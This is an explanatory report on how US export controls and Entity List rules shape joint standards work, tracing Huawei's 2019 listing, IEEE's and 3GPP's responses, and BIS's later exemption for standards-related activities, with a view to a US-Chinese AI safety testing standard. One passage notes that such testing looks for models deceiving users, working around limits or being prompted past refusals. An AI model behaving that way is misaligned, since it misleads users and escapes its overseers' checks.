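# Joint AI Safety Standards under US and Chinese Export Controls and Entity Listings

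## How export controls reach a standards meeting

A technical standard specifies how a product or process should work, or how to test it, so that many organisations can work in the same way. Phones from rival makers can use the same network because the makers follow the same standard. Engineers from competing companies and countries write standards together in organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and 3GPP, the partnership of regional bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods and technical knowledge abroad.

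The United States and China each restrict exports to the other. The US government also lists foreign organisations, many of them Chinese companies and laboratories, that nobody may supply with US goods or technology without a licence. To write a shared standard for testing the safety of artificial intelligence, experts from both countries, possibly including some from listed organisations, would need to exchange technical information for months or years. Telecommunications engineers faced this problem first. After the Chinese equipment maker Huawei was listed in 2019, US companies had to work out what their staff could say at standards meetings that Huawei's staff also attended.

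### How a standard gets made

Standards bodies follow different procedures, but the AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks AI standards, finds the same six broad stages in all of them, beginning with a proposal and a drafting group. At ISO, whose members are national standards bodies, the relevant committee votes on a proposal for a new project over three months. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group, where they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, and revise the draft until they agree. The full committee then comments on the text before every ISO member can vote on it. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then passes a final two-month yes-or-no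 vote on the same terms, ISO publishes it.

Companies join 3GPP through one of the seven regional bodies that jointly run it, which include CCSA from China and ATIS from the United States. Under the working procedures of 3GPP (2025), a new piece of work needs the support of at least four member companies, which are supposed to keep contributing until the drafting ends. The technical groups try to reach consensus. If they can't, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast.

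Conformity assessment follows a standard's publication. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes it as showing that a product, process, system, person or body meets specified requirements. A laboratory may do this, or manufacturers may meet at a "plugfest", where competitors connect their products to see what fails.

Participants disclose technical information at every stage of writing a standard. An engineer who wants her method included has to convince competitors that it works, so she brings measurements, and the competitors ask how she got them. Opponents of a text disclose information too. When an ISO draft fails its final vote, the committee reconsiders it in light of the technical reasons they gave. The Linux Foundation hosts many open-source software projects, and its guide *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* points out that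 experts sometimes hold their first discussions in settings that are not fully public, and that the final standard will often leave out some of the technology they shared.

### When a remark counts as an export

The main US rules on commercial exports are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. In BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, "export" covers any transmission out of the United States, including a draft emailed to someone abroad. It also covers the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS calls a "deemed export" and treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Technology can be released through a conversation, a written exchange, or an inspection that reveals how something works. An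 American who explains an unpublished design to a Chinese engineer in a Dallas hotel has therefore made an export to China, or to Canada if the engineer has since become a Canadian citizen.

Suppose an engineer at a company in San Diego has written a twelve-page proposal for how a phone should switch from one mast to the next on a fast train. It contains an algorithm, test results from her company's prototype and some sample code. She wants to email it to the forty people in her working group, one of whom works for a Chinese company on the US list. This section first applies the ordinary rules to her email, without the exemption for standards work that BIS introduced later.

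She first asks whether she is sending technology or software at all. BIS defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, in any form, including speech, formulae, tables and specifications. Her algorithm and test results fit that definition, and the sample code is software. Her covering note, which asks to move the discussion to Thursday, is neither, so the EAR do not apply to it. A fair share of what people say in standards meetings is also neither. But the boundary is not sharp. A careful lawyer might well call even a single sentence technology, such as "We tried that and it failed above 200 kilometres an hour."

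A proposal is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the rules cover it, if it is in the United States or is of US origin, wherever it travels, unless an exclusion applies. A German participant who forwards an American colleague's draft from Munich to Beijing is therefore handling US technology and has to follow US rules. A draft that he wrote himself from his own company's work normally falls outside them. In most cases, controlled US technology can make up as much as 25% of his draft's value before a transfer to China comes under the EAR, provided that his company has filed a one-time report with BIS. The burden in a mixed working group therefore falls mainly on the Americans, who may have to stay silent on a point that a European competitor can discuss freely.

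The most useful exclusion for standards work is the one for published information, in section 734.7. Technology is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is unlimited distribution at a conference that the interested public can attend. A document that is sold can also qualify, as long as anyone may buy it. The engineer can therefore send anything she copied from an older public standard, but the exclusion does not cover her new test results, because the mailing list reaches only members. Another exclusion, for fundamental research, covers the work of university scientists who are free to publish their findings, but not results that a company has kept confidential.

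Section 734.7 also exempts a manuscript that an author submits for publication to journal editors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference. A draft sent to a closed working group does not clearly fit any of these cases, even when everyone involved expects the final standard to be public. The Linux Foundation attributes the problem to this delay before publication, since open-source programmers post each change immediately, while a standards group might not publish until it has finished.

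Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that technology needs a licence. BIS names sensitive items on its Commerce Control List and labels everything else EAR99, and a US company can normally send EAR99 technology to an ordinary firm in Germany, Korea or China without a licence. If the engineer's proposal is EAR99, she can send thirty-nine of her forty copies without a licence, but the fortieth needs one because its recipient works for a company on the Entity List.

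Her options are all poor. She can drop the listed company from the email, but 3GPP gives every member the right to attend its technical meetings, and a group can hardly reach consensus when only some members see the proposals. Her employer can post the draft on the open web first, which takes it outside the EAR but shows it to every competitor before anyone has accepted it. It can also apply for a licence, or she can say less. The law firm Mayer Brown explained on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, that US companies worried their staff would inadvertently break the law in bodies where Huawei took part. The exemption in section 734.10 addresses that worry for low-level technology like hers, if the group intends to publish its standard.

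### What a listing does, and how an organisation gets one

An organisation on the Entity List is called a listed entity. Each entry specifies which items need a licence, and for many entries that means everything subject to the EAR, including items classified as EAR99. The requirement applies whenever the listed entity is a party to the transaction, for instance as buyer, consignee or end user. BIS also withdraws almost all licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain items without applying for a licence. A September 2025 rule would extend the same treatment to firms at least half owned by listed entities, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

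A company on the Entity List can still join a standards body, attend its meetings, vote, and disclose as much as it likes about its own designs. Americans can listen, since receiving technology is not exporting it, but they can't reply freely because they must consider whether a reply would be an export.

To list an organisation, the US government needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The examples in BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons in ways contrary to US interests, and obstructing an official check on where exported goods ended up. An organisation can also qualify if its government persistently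 refuses to cooperate with such checks.

The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, decides which organisations are on the Entity List. Any member agency can propose an entry, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add an organisation, but a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. A dissatisfied agency can appeal to two higher bodies and finally to the President. A listed organisation can request removal in writing, but it has no administrative appeal against a refusal. If Washington wanted to take a Chinese laboratory off the list to bring it into a joint project, one department could block the removal in committee, and the others would have to appeal.

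BIS reviews a licence application under the policy stated in the company's Entity List entry. Some entries provide for case-by-case review and others for a presumption of denial. The policy can depend on how advanced the technology is. For example, BIS reviews applications to send certain foreign-made items to one group of listed companies case by case if the items can support only telecom equipment below the 5G level. Licensing suits a shipment whose contents the exporter knows in advance, but it suits a meeting badly because nobody can apply in time for permission to answer a question that a delegate has just asked.

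### What a safety standard for AI would contain

Frontier model evaluation means testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or can break into a computer network on its own. They might also look for signs that it deceives users or works around its limits, and try prompts designed to get past its refusals.

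A standard for this work would contain test methods, thresholds and reporting formats. The methods would specify details such as the types of task, how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, and how hard testers must try to elicit its best performance. A score means little without those details, since a model that fails a hacking task on one attempt may succeed on the twentieth. The thresholds would define which results count as dangerous, and perhaps what a developer should do when a model reaches them. The reporting format would let a laboratory in Beijing read a result from San Francisco and know what the testers did.

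The finished text could be public, like a telecom specification, but some of the material behind it would have to stay private. Testers keep a held-out set of questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Publishing those questions to remove them from the EAR's scope would make them useless for testing. To agree on a threshold, each side might also want to see how the other's models scored and how its testers got the models to perform. Developers have commercial and security reasons to hide both.

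A joint standard of this kind survives the export controls only if it meets three conditions. First, the exchange must stay lawful. Experts from both countries, including any from listed organisations, must be able to share what the work requires without breaking either government's rules. Second, both sides must keep attending. Companies may stay away or send silent delegates when their lawyers are unsure, even if the law would have allowed them to speak. 3GPP's rules offer a rough measure of attendance, since a company loses its vote in a group after missing three ordinary face-to-face meetings in a row. Third, both sides must use the result, as 3GPP's members promise to do "to the extent feasible" when they join. For AI, use would mean that developers or government testers in the United States and in China run the agreed tests on their own models and report in the agreed form.

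## Huawei in 3GPP and IEEE after its 2019 listing

On 16 May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, along with 68 of its affiliates outside the United States. The affiliates had addresses in 26 places, from Belgium to Vietnam. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it listed them because it believed Huawei would otherwise use them to evade its own listing. It cited a federal indictment in New York, in which prosecutors had accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran. The affiliates included the chip designer HiSilicon, which co-signs some of Huawei's standards proposals, but also a small-loan company and a training school in Shenzhen.

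The listing covered everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology, and BIS reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. Huawei said in a statement quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Huawei moves to reassure global partners* that it belonged to more than 400 standards organisations, industry alliances and open-source communities, held more than 400 key positions in them and had submitted nearly 60,000 proposals. These are public-relations figures that count large and small bodies alike, but nobody disputed that Huawei was one of the main contributors to 5G.

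### Ninety days for 5G

Four days after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) softened it with a *Temporary General License* (2019), which anyone could use without applying. From 20 May to 19 August, the licence allowed people to keep existing networks running, support handsets already on sale, tell Huawei about security flaws in its products, and develop 5G standards. For the standards work, BIS authorised engagement with Huawei "as necessary" within a "duly recognized international standards body". It named eight examples, including ISO, 3GPP, 3GPP's European partner ETSI, and IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), a US-based professional association that publishes journals and writes standards.

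For those four activities, the licence only restored the rules in force on 15 May. Americans could again send Huawei any technology that they could send to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. Technology sensitive enough to need a licence for China still needed one. Before each export, the exporter also had to write a statement explaining how the export fell within the licence's terms, and keep it on file. Like a licence application, this requirement suits a shipment of router parts better than a conversation.

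The licence also did not cover groups working on anything other than 5G. They had to rely on the ordinary exclusion for published information, and some of them did not trust it.

### IEEE's reviewers

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group whose members include Apple, Intel and Qualcomm, "temporarily restricted" Huawei's participation within days of the listing, according to TechNode's *Huawei shrugs off impact of losing access to standards setters* (2019). Huawei complained that "a handful" of organisations had suspended some work with it under political pressure, but said most carried on as usual.

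IEEE's case is easier to follow because IEEE wrote its rules down. On 22 May it told its members and staff how to deal with listed companies and their employees. Huawei engineers could stay members, buy journals, speak at open conferences and submit papers. They could not order an IEEE hat or coffee mug for shipment from the United States, or join non-public meetings that involved technical discussion, including conference planning meetings.

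The rule that caused the uproar concerned peer review, in which a journal's editors ask other specialists to criticize an unpublished manuscript before deciding whether to print it. Under IEEE's guidance, Huawei staff could not see anyone else's submission until IEEE had accepted it, so they could act as reviewers only after the decision had been made.

IEEE, a New York corporation, reminded its volunteers that violating export rules can bring large fines or prison. Its fear of penalties was reasonable, but its bar on Huawei reviewers went further than the law required, because the exclusion in section 734.7 for manuscripts submitted for publication does not depend on who employs the reviewer. In its guidance, IEEE quoted other parts of that section to explain why Huawei staff could still attend open conferences.

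Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports that the China Computer Federation, a professional society, announced it would suspend its dealings with IEEE. IEEE gave way on 2 June. Its president, Moura (2019), told members in *A message from the IEEE President* that IEEE had asked the US government how far the controls applied to its activities, and that Huawei's employees could again edit and review. The replacement guidance from IEEE (2019) distinguished the listed company from its employees, who could now have items such as a coffee mug sent to their homes, and dropped the ban on joining non-public technical meetings.

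None of this affected IEEE's standards work, in which Huawei participated throughout. The IEEE Standards Association, which runs that work, had its own rules, dated 19 May, a day before the temporary licence took effect. A listed company could attend public sessions, propose technology, give presentations and vote, and other participants could debate its proposals with it. The association relied on the export-control exclusion for meetings open to the interested public.

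Even these rules confused people. Their last clause, on leadership meetings, ended by forbidding listed companies to join "meetings or communications that involve technical discussions". Read on its own, that wording would override the rest of the rules. A member of the group that writes the Wi-Fi standard pointed this out on its mailing list, in a thread headed *IEEE Standards Association Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity*, and asked the IEEE Standards Association to clarify whether the ban applied only to leadership meetings. The revised rules that the association issued on 23 May kept the sentence, so they did not settle the question for engineers from Intel or Huawei. The association told participants to consult their own lawyers about private conversations.

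IEEE had faced a similar problem in 2003, when the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers US economic sanctions, told it that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran because the office considered editing a service to a sanctioned country. IEEE needed about half a year to get that ruling changed, and in April 2004 the office accepted that its peer review and copy-editing needed no licence. In 2019, by contrast, IEEE restricted its members on its own reading of the rules, and reversed the restriction eleven days later, after an enquiry to Washington. Members in China saw little difference between a restriction IEEE adopted out of legal caution and one imposed by a regulator.

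### Why 3GPP carried on

3GPP never restricted Huawei, partly because of 3GPP's legal form. 3GPP's *Legal Matters* describes the partnership as a collaborative activity of its regional standards bodies and "not a legal entity". Unlike IEEE, which is a New York corporation, 3GPP has no corporation of its own, so the duty to obey export law falls on each partner and member company under the laws that apply to it. The American partner, ATIS, also did not control who could join, since 3GPP admits members of any partner body, including China's CCSA.

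A few months before the listing, Adrian Scrase, chief technology officer of operations at ETSI, told Fierce Wireless that "geopolitics can play no role" in writing standards. The article, *Huawei maintains seat at standards table despite geopolitical woes* (2019), reports that 3GPP had about 640 member companies, up from roughly 400 a couple of years earlier.

American delegates needed a legal basis for continuing to work with Huawei, and 3GPP set one out in a statement included in the papers for its June 2019 plenary. 3GPP uploads every technical paper a company submits to a public file server on receipt, anyone can subscribe to its email lists, and its meeting minutes are public. It argued that the information in all three is therefore "available to the public without restrictions", which makes it published under section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations. On this argument,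 Huawei may read a Qualcomm proposal on the same terms as any member of the public. 3GPP said that meetings would continue with "business as usual".

This seems right for documents, because uploading a paper publishes it, so Huawei never gets it before the public does. Publishing papers also required little change from 3GPP's members, who were already doing it. A company that has patented a method can publish it and still collect royalties from everyone who uses it, and 3GPP asks members at every meeting to declare patents that a standard might need.

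The argument is weaker for speech. 3GPP reasoned that because it publishes the minutes, whatever delegates say in a meeting is public too. But minutes are summaries, so if an American engineer explains over ten minutes why a design fails and the minutes record that the group "noted" the paper, the explanation never becomes public. A better argument would be that the meeting itself was open to the interested public, since any company can join a partner body. BIS had accepted in earlier guidance that a conference stays open if it charges a reasonable fee and admits only technically qualified people, but it had not said whether a 3GPP working group counts as such a gathering.

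3GPP also conceded that the argument did not cover what delegates told each other in informal meetings and corridors without intending it for a 3GPP document, because that information was non-public. For this it relied on the temporary licence, which it read too broadly. It told members that there were "no restrictions" on giving Huawei non-public information needed for 5G standards, but BIS had expressly kept the licensing requirements that already applied to China. Members who relied on this could have breached those requirements by sharing, for example, sensitive encryption technology. 3GPP did end its statement by making each member responsible for its own compliance and advising it to consult its own lawyers.

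Other bodies adopted the same reasoning. In *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019), the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core protocols, told participants that it was in the United States and had to obey US law, but that the EAR generally do not apply to work on its way to open publication. OIF, an industry forum for optical networking, declared that what its members disclosed in open activities was "published". In February 2020 the Geneva-based Ecma International took the same position in its *Statement regarding standardization activities* (2020). The most careful version came from oneM2M (2019), a sister project of 3GPP for connected devices, which extended the argument to side meetings only if any participant could walk in and the results became public. All of these are the bodies' own opinions of the law, and no regulator had approved them.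 The bodies also had a strong interest in reaching these opinions.

### The corridors at Newport Beach

The 3GPP plenary in the first week of June 2019 met in Newport Beach, California, so every conversation with a Huawei delegate took place on US soil. The document list that 3GPP published for its system architecture group looks normal. Huawei and HiSilicon co-signed a paper with Nokia and Telecom Italia, and Huawei proposed a new study with the three big Chinese operators. The same agenda includes papers from Qualcomm and one that an Intel engineer led with the Chinese phone maker vivo. Companies may have planned many of these papers before the listing, which was less than three weeks old, but the group was still taking submissions from two listed companies.

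Dave and Prentice (2019), in *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout*, reported for Reuters that Intel, Qualcomm, the research firm InterDigital and the South Korean operator LG Uplus had told staff to stop informal conversations with Huawei. They cited people familiar with the matter. Intel and Qualcomm confirmed that they had given staff compliance instructions but would not describe them, and LG Uplus said it was "voluntarily refraining" from contact but denied having a formal policy. The law did not require companies to stop these conversations. Commerce had repeated that week that the 5G provision allowed companies to engage with Huawei in standards bodies, and Doug Jacobson, an export controls lawyer in Washington, called the bans on contact "excessive" because the rules restrict technology transfers, not conversations.

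Much of this work depends on informal talk. Delegates who disagree in the main session meet in small groups to try to persuade each other, and they discuss proprietary work more willingly there than on the record. Balazs Bertenyi of Nokia, one of 3GPP's three chairmen, told the meeting that 3GPP would document more of these "offline" sessions than usual and publish the records. This was sensible because it brought more conversations within the scope of the publication argument. But engineers who know their remarks will be published will be less open about proprietary work.

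*5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics* (Dano, 2019) quotes a similar account from Mike Thelander, an analyst who has followed 3GPP meetings for years. He wrote that much of the work on contentious points used to happen in hallways during coffee breaks, but "not anymore if it involves Huawei and a US-based company." He understood that the companies had set these rules for themselves. He had also heard from one western operator that Huawei had its own restrictions and did not want to deal with the operator's American employees, or even hold a conference call with a foreigner who was in the United States. If so, Huawei was avoiding people it was free to talk to. Thelander guessed that Huawei did not want to make its position worse, and didn't rule out "a bit of spite".

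By June, Scrase, who also ran 3GPP's permanent support team, sounded different. He told the Financial Times that, if the situation lasted, it "could have a dramatic impact on future standardization". Asked at about the same time, 3GPP's spokesman was still saying it was business as usual. Both statements may have been accurate, because the formal procedure had not changed but the informal process that fed into it had.

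### What BIS said in August

The temporary licence was due to expire on 19 August. BIS extended it to 18 November for networks, handsets and security research, but deleted the paragraph on 5G standards, which had given American engineers relief for that work three months earlier. The notice in the Federal Register (2019) gives one reason for the deletion, that "existing provisions of the EAR suffice" to deal with standards bodies. On the same day, BIS added another 46 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, bringing the total to 114.

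The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the paragraph on 5G standards in Huawei's temporary general licence with its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities*, which answered questions it had received since May 2019. Lawyers for 26 standards bodies had petitioned for an exception designed for their work. The two-page opinion instead gives six examples of what people may not do without a licence when Huawei or another listed entity is involved.

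BIS's examples of prohibited activity include taking part in non-public working or study groups, or in non-public committee sessions (in person or by phone or video), where anyone releases controlled technology. Another example covers email and document stores, including giving a listed company access to files on a closed website. BIS also ruled out handing over blueprints, flowcharts, schematics or prototypes, and giving presentations or demonstrations in non-public settings. The last example bars sharing position papers, including drafts and edits, that disclose technology "without the intent of it being made publicly available", for instance in a final standards report.

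The first five examples apply only to "such technology or software", which BIS had defined a few lines earlier as technology subject to the EAR and not published under section 734.7. This makes them less useful than they look, because delegates already knew that they could not give Huawei unpublished US technology. They had asked when something said or circulated in a standards group counts as published, which the examples do not explain.

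The sixth example makes the rule even harder to apply. The San Diego engineer's proposal for handing over calls on a fast train is before a group that shares drafts only with members but will publish the finished standard. She intends the contents to become public, so if the converse of the sixth example holds, she may send her draft to the Huawei delegate. But she would be emailing unpublished technology to a closed list, which the third example forbids. BIS also added that exchanges "not made available to the public" fall outside section 734.7. Her company's lawyer would surely tell her not to send it.

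Some of the remaining uncertainty was about routine practices. Many standards bodies charge for membership, sell the final document, or forbid members to share drafts. BIS acknowledged that some bodies publish drafts, some publish only the final text, and some publish nothing, but it did not say which of these practices a body would have to give up. IEEE had by then told staff of listed employers that, in its view, open meetings qualified even if there were membership criteria. Anyone who wanted BIS's view could apply for an advisory opinion on a specific scenario.

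A body could avoid the problem by publishing everything on the open web, as 3GPP does, but many keep drafts private, partly so that everyone who sees one has first agreed to the body's patent rules. If outsiders can follow the work, a patent holder who has not agreed to those rules can watch the group build the patented invention into the standard, say nothing, and demand payment once products depend on it. 3GPP accepts this risk, but a smaller consortium may not want to. In practice, the August opinion therefore affected closed industry groups most. For 3GPP, it mostly meant that informal conversations around meetings were no longer covered, since the publication argument had never applied to them and the temporary licence no longer did.

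Specialists disagreed about how bad this was. In FreightWaves' *BIS advisory cautions tech firms in standards-setting bodies*, Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at BIS until 2017, said that most releases in international standards work were "clearly published" and that companies with good advice could be confident of it. He also said that many participants had hoped for guidance on the less clear cases, but BIS had answered with a list of prohibitions. *Commerce Department Adds 46 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019), a client note from the law firm Covington, concluded from the opinion that open meetings were safe but releasing non-public technology was not. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019), thought the deletion "could well have a chilling effect". It pointed out that applying for a licence would not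 help, because Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had just said that no specific licences were being granted for anything.

Wolf is probably right about the law, and Wiley Rein is probably right about how companies behave, since an employer may gain little when its engineer speaks and could face prosecution if she misjudges what the law allows.

### How much changed

Lawyers later described the effect as settled fact. National Law Review's *Recent Regulatory Developments*, for example, says the listing led US and other companies to limit their participation in standard-setting. The Reuters and Light Reading reports are better evidence because they come from people who were there, but they describe one week in June 2019 and rest largely on unnamed sources. Reuters also noted that several workers at smaller telecom firms had received no such instructions, and that it was unclear how far companies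 had curtailed communications across the industry. None of these accounts gives the number of delegates, papers or chairmanships before and after the listing.

3GPP publishes the records needed for a count. Its attendance records list every member company and whether it attended each meeting. One file from 3GPP (2021) covers six meetings of a single working group around the time of the listing, two of them in China and two in Reno, Nevada. The document lists name the companies behind each paper. Members had filed almost a million written contributions on 5G by October 2023, according to PYMNTS (2024), and a large share came from a handful of companies. That total at least rules out the collapse of 3GPP's work that some feared in 2019, when analysts at the bank Jefferies described the risk of 3GPP breaking down as "pretty high".

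A before-and-after comparison would still have to account for the pandemic and the release cycle. 3GPP moved its meetings online in early 2020, less than a year after the listing, which made attendance cheaper and ended corridor conversations for every company. The number of papers also rises and falls as each release of the standard nears completion. A fair design would compare how American companies behaved towards Huawei with how they behaved towards a Chinese company that was not on the list, such as vivo, at the same meetings. Co-signed papers would be a good measure, because two companies rarely sign the same proposal without having talked first. Attendance would be a poor measure, because nobody reported that Intel or Huawei stopped attending, and attendance records don't distinguish a delegate who sits through a session in silence from one who negotiates a compromise outside it.

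The best official statement on Huawei's attendance dates from June 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had listed the company, wrote that Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates "continue to participate in many important international standards organizations" alongside US companies. By then BIS was worried about US participation, and said that US companies had to be able to work in these bodies so that their proposals got full consideration. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced at the same time that the August 2019 opinion was no longer in effect, and BIS replaced it with an exemption for standards work.

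## The US exemption for standards work, 2020 to 2024

BIS has issued three versions of the exemption for standards work, in June 2020, September 2022 and July 2024. Each was an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. In the second and third, BIS fixed problems that companies and standards bodies had raised in comments on the previous version.

### Huawei and nobody else

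The first version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), rewrote the 93 entries that cover Huawei and its 114 affiliates. Americans still needed a licence to send them almost anything subject to the EAR. They could release technology to Huawei without a licence only if it was EAR99 or restricted on the Commerce Control List solely for anti-terrorism reasons, and only in a "standards organization" to help develop or revise a "standard". Anti-terrorism controls are the lightest on the list and mainly affect exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, so ordinary Chinese companies could already receive this technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* called the change a return to the "status quo ante" for standards work only. Disclosures to Huawei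 for commercial purposes were still controlled.

Under this rule, the San Diego engineer with the train handover proposal could have sent a Huawei delegate her algorithm and test results, but not her sample code, because the rule covered technology and not software. The rule did not apply to sharing with any listed company other than Huawei.

She also had to decide whether her group counted as a standards organisation. BIS had taken its definitions from Circular A-119, the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on using privately written standards. The circular describes a "voluntary consensus standards body" as having features such as openness, consensus and an appeals process. Industry consortia that charged for membership or had no appeals process could not tell whether they qualified, and neither could organisations that ran certification programmes.

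BIS received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry bodies. All were broadly in favour, but most warned that the uncertainty remained, and eight pointed out that other listed organisations also belonged to standards bodies. In bodies whose members are countries, such as ISO, delegates declare a country but need not name an employer. Some name one anyway, but often too late for others to know when a meeting starts. An American in such a meeting might be unable to find out whether a listed company was represented, so the safe course was to say little.

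### From the organisation to the activity

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) dropped both borrowed definitions. The new rules depended on the activity rather than the type of organisation, so a consortium no longer had to prove that it was eligible as a body. BIS defined a "standards-related activity" as developing, adopting or applying a standard with the intent to publish the result.

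The 2022 rule also covered software, as eleven commenters had asked. Standards groups often write reference software, such as the engineer's sample code, to show members how a proposed idea would perform, and it is not meant for a finished product. Six commenters also asked for encryption to be covered, since a 5G standard has to specify how phones and networks protect their traffic. BIS added some software and technology for encrypting and decrypting data, of the sort found in smartphones, printers and toys.

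BIS announced in *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* (2022) that the exemption now applied to every organisation on the Entity List, but it lifted only the licence requirement in section 744.11, the general provision for organisations that act against US interests. It did not cover organisations listed under other provisions, and BIS later counted more than 400 of these added since June 2020. An American who found that a delegate's employer was on the list therefore had to check which section its entry cited. The exemption also did not cover restricted parties outside the Entity List, such as companies that BIS treats as military end users.

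The Telecommunications Industry Association (2023), which writes standards and has more than 400 manufacturers and vendors as members, told BIS that the 2022 rule needed no further changes, only three clarifications. First, the rule defined a standard as something with which compliance "is not mandatory", but regulators sometimes make a voluntary standard compulsory later, as the US telecom regulator did with the association's standard for hearing aids. Second, some bodies give their final texts only to members, and the rule did not specify whether those texts count as published. Third, the rule required an intent that the standard "will be" published, which, read literally, excluded work on a standard already in print.

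### What moved BIS in 2024

Other industries were less satisfied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sided with them in its July 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*. BIS wrote that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies", partly because listed organisations other than Huawei were taking part. It added that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings because its export controls made them less open. One commenter expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend.

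Some commenters worried about security. One argued that if listed companies are shut out, they may keep the vulnerabilities they find to themselves while they build competing standards. Another said its organisation misses timely information about cyber incidents when the rules keep it from exchanges that fall outside the definition of standards work.

The most common practical complaint across both rounds of comments was the burden of checking who was present. Thirteen of the 22 commenters in 2020 raised the regulatory burden, and six of them described having to constantly compare membership lists with a changing Entity List. After the 2022 rule, commenters added that standards bodies would have to separate their standards work from everything else they do and pay someone to monitor what members write to each other. A company the size of Intel can afford that more easily than a small consortium.

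These comments are decent evidence that American companies were cautious. They match what reporters heard at Newport Beach in 2019, and BIS accepted them although they reflected badly on its own listings. They are much weaker evidence that the standards suffered. BIS names no company that stopped contributing and no meeting that moved abroad, and the withholding of vulnerability reports was a commenter's prediction. The commenters were also asking for fewer restrictions on themselves.

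### The test as it stands

In July 2024 BIS moved the exemption from section 744.11, which deals with listed organisations, to section 734.10, which deals with the scope of the EAR. The earlier rules had waived a licence requirement but left the release subject to the EAR, so the exporter still had to keep records and check every other control. A release that qualifies under section 734.10 is outside the EAR, so it no longer matters which provision a recipient is listed under or whether the recipient is a military end user. If the suspended Affiliates Rule, which would extend listings to subsidiaries, came into force, it would not affect a qualifying release either.

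A release qualifies only if it is for a standards-related activity. The current text of section 734.10, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*, defines this as developing, adopting or applying a standard, and it expressly includes conformity assessment procedures. Revising, interpreting, implementing and maintaining a standard all count. A standard is any document that provides, for common and repeated use, rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or for related processes and production methods.

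The release must then meet at least one condition in each of two parts. The first part limits the class of item. The technology or software must be one of the following (the codes are entries on the Commerce Control List):

1. EAR99.
2. On the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only.
3. Specifically for developing, producing or using cryptographic functionality, and within certain entries. These are software under 5D002.b or 5D002.c.1 (for equipment in 5A002.a and .c only), technology under 5E002 (for equipment in 5A002.a, .b and .c), and technology for the same software (for equipment in 5A002.a and .c only).
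4. Spacecraft software under 9D515, except 9D515.d and .e, or technology under 9E515.a, .b or .f (limited to technology for 9A515.a.4).

The second part requires the standards-related activity to be for a published standard or to take place with the intent that the resulting standard will be published. Section 734.7 defines "published" as available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination.

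The exemption requires only that a group intend to publish the standard. The technology that people release while writing it can stay private, so an engineer may explain a failed design to a closed working group even if the explanation is never published. If the group later abandons its draft, nothing in the exemption's wording makes the earlier exchanges unlawful.

### Three releases to a Huawei delegate

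The engineer's handover proposal qualifies for the exemption because it is EAR99, her group is writing a standard, and the group will publish the finished text. She may email all of it, including the sample code, to a closed mailing list that includes a Huawei delegate. Under the advisory opinion of August 2019, her lawyer would have stopped her. She may also discuss the proposal with the delegate one-to-one, since she is still trying to get the standard agreed. BIS warned in 2022 that one-to-one discussions unrelated to a standards activity fall outside the exemption, so she would need a licence to tell him how her company builds its prototype so cheaply.

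Now suppose that the same group is choosing a cipher to protect calls, and a colleague believes that the favourite is weak. His company has built software that breaks it, and he wants to send the program to everyone to prove it. He meets the second part of the test, because he is doing standards work and the group will publish, but he fails the first. BIS exempted functions that encrypt and decrypt data, and stated that no other cryptanalytic items, meaning tools for breaking encryption, were included. He also can't count on posting the program online first, because the exclusion for published information doesn't cover certain encryption software. He can describe the weakness only as far as his lawyers think he can without releasing controlled technology, which might not be enough to persuade anyone, even though the group's security depends on a frank exchange.

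In the third release, the engineer proposes the same EAR99 algorithm, but this time her company is agreeing on a private specification for railway radios with three others, including Huawei. They will share the specification only with customers who license it. The exemption does not cover this release because the companies do not intend to publish the specification. BIS wrote in 2022 that without an intent to publish, a release to a listed organisation needs a licence even if the technology is EAR99.

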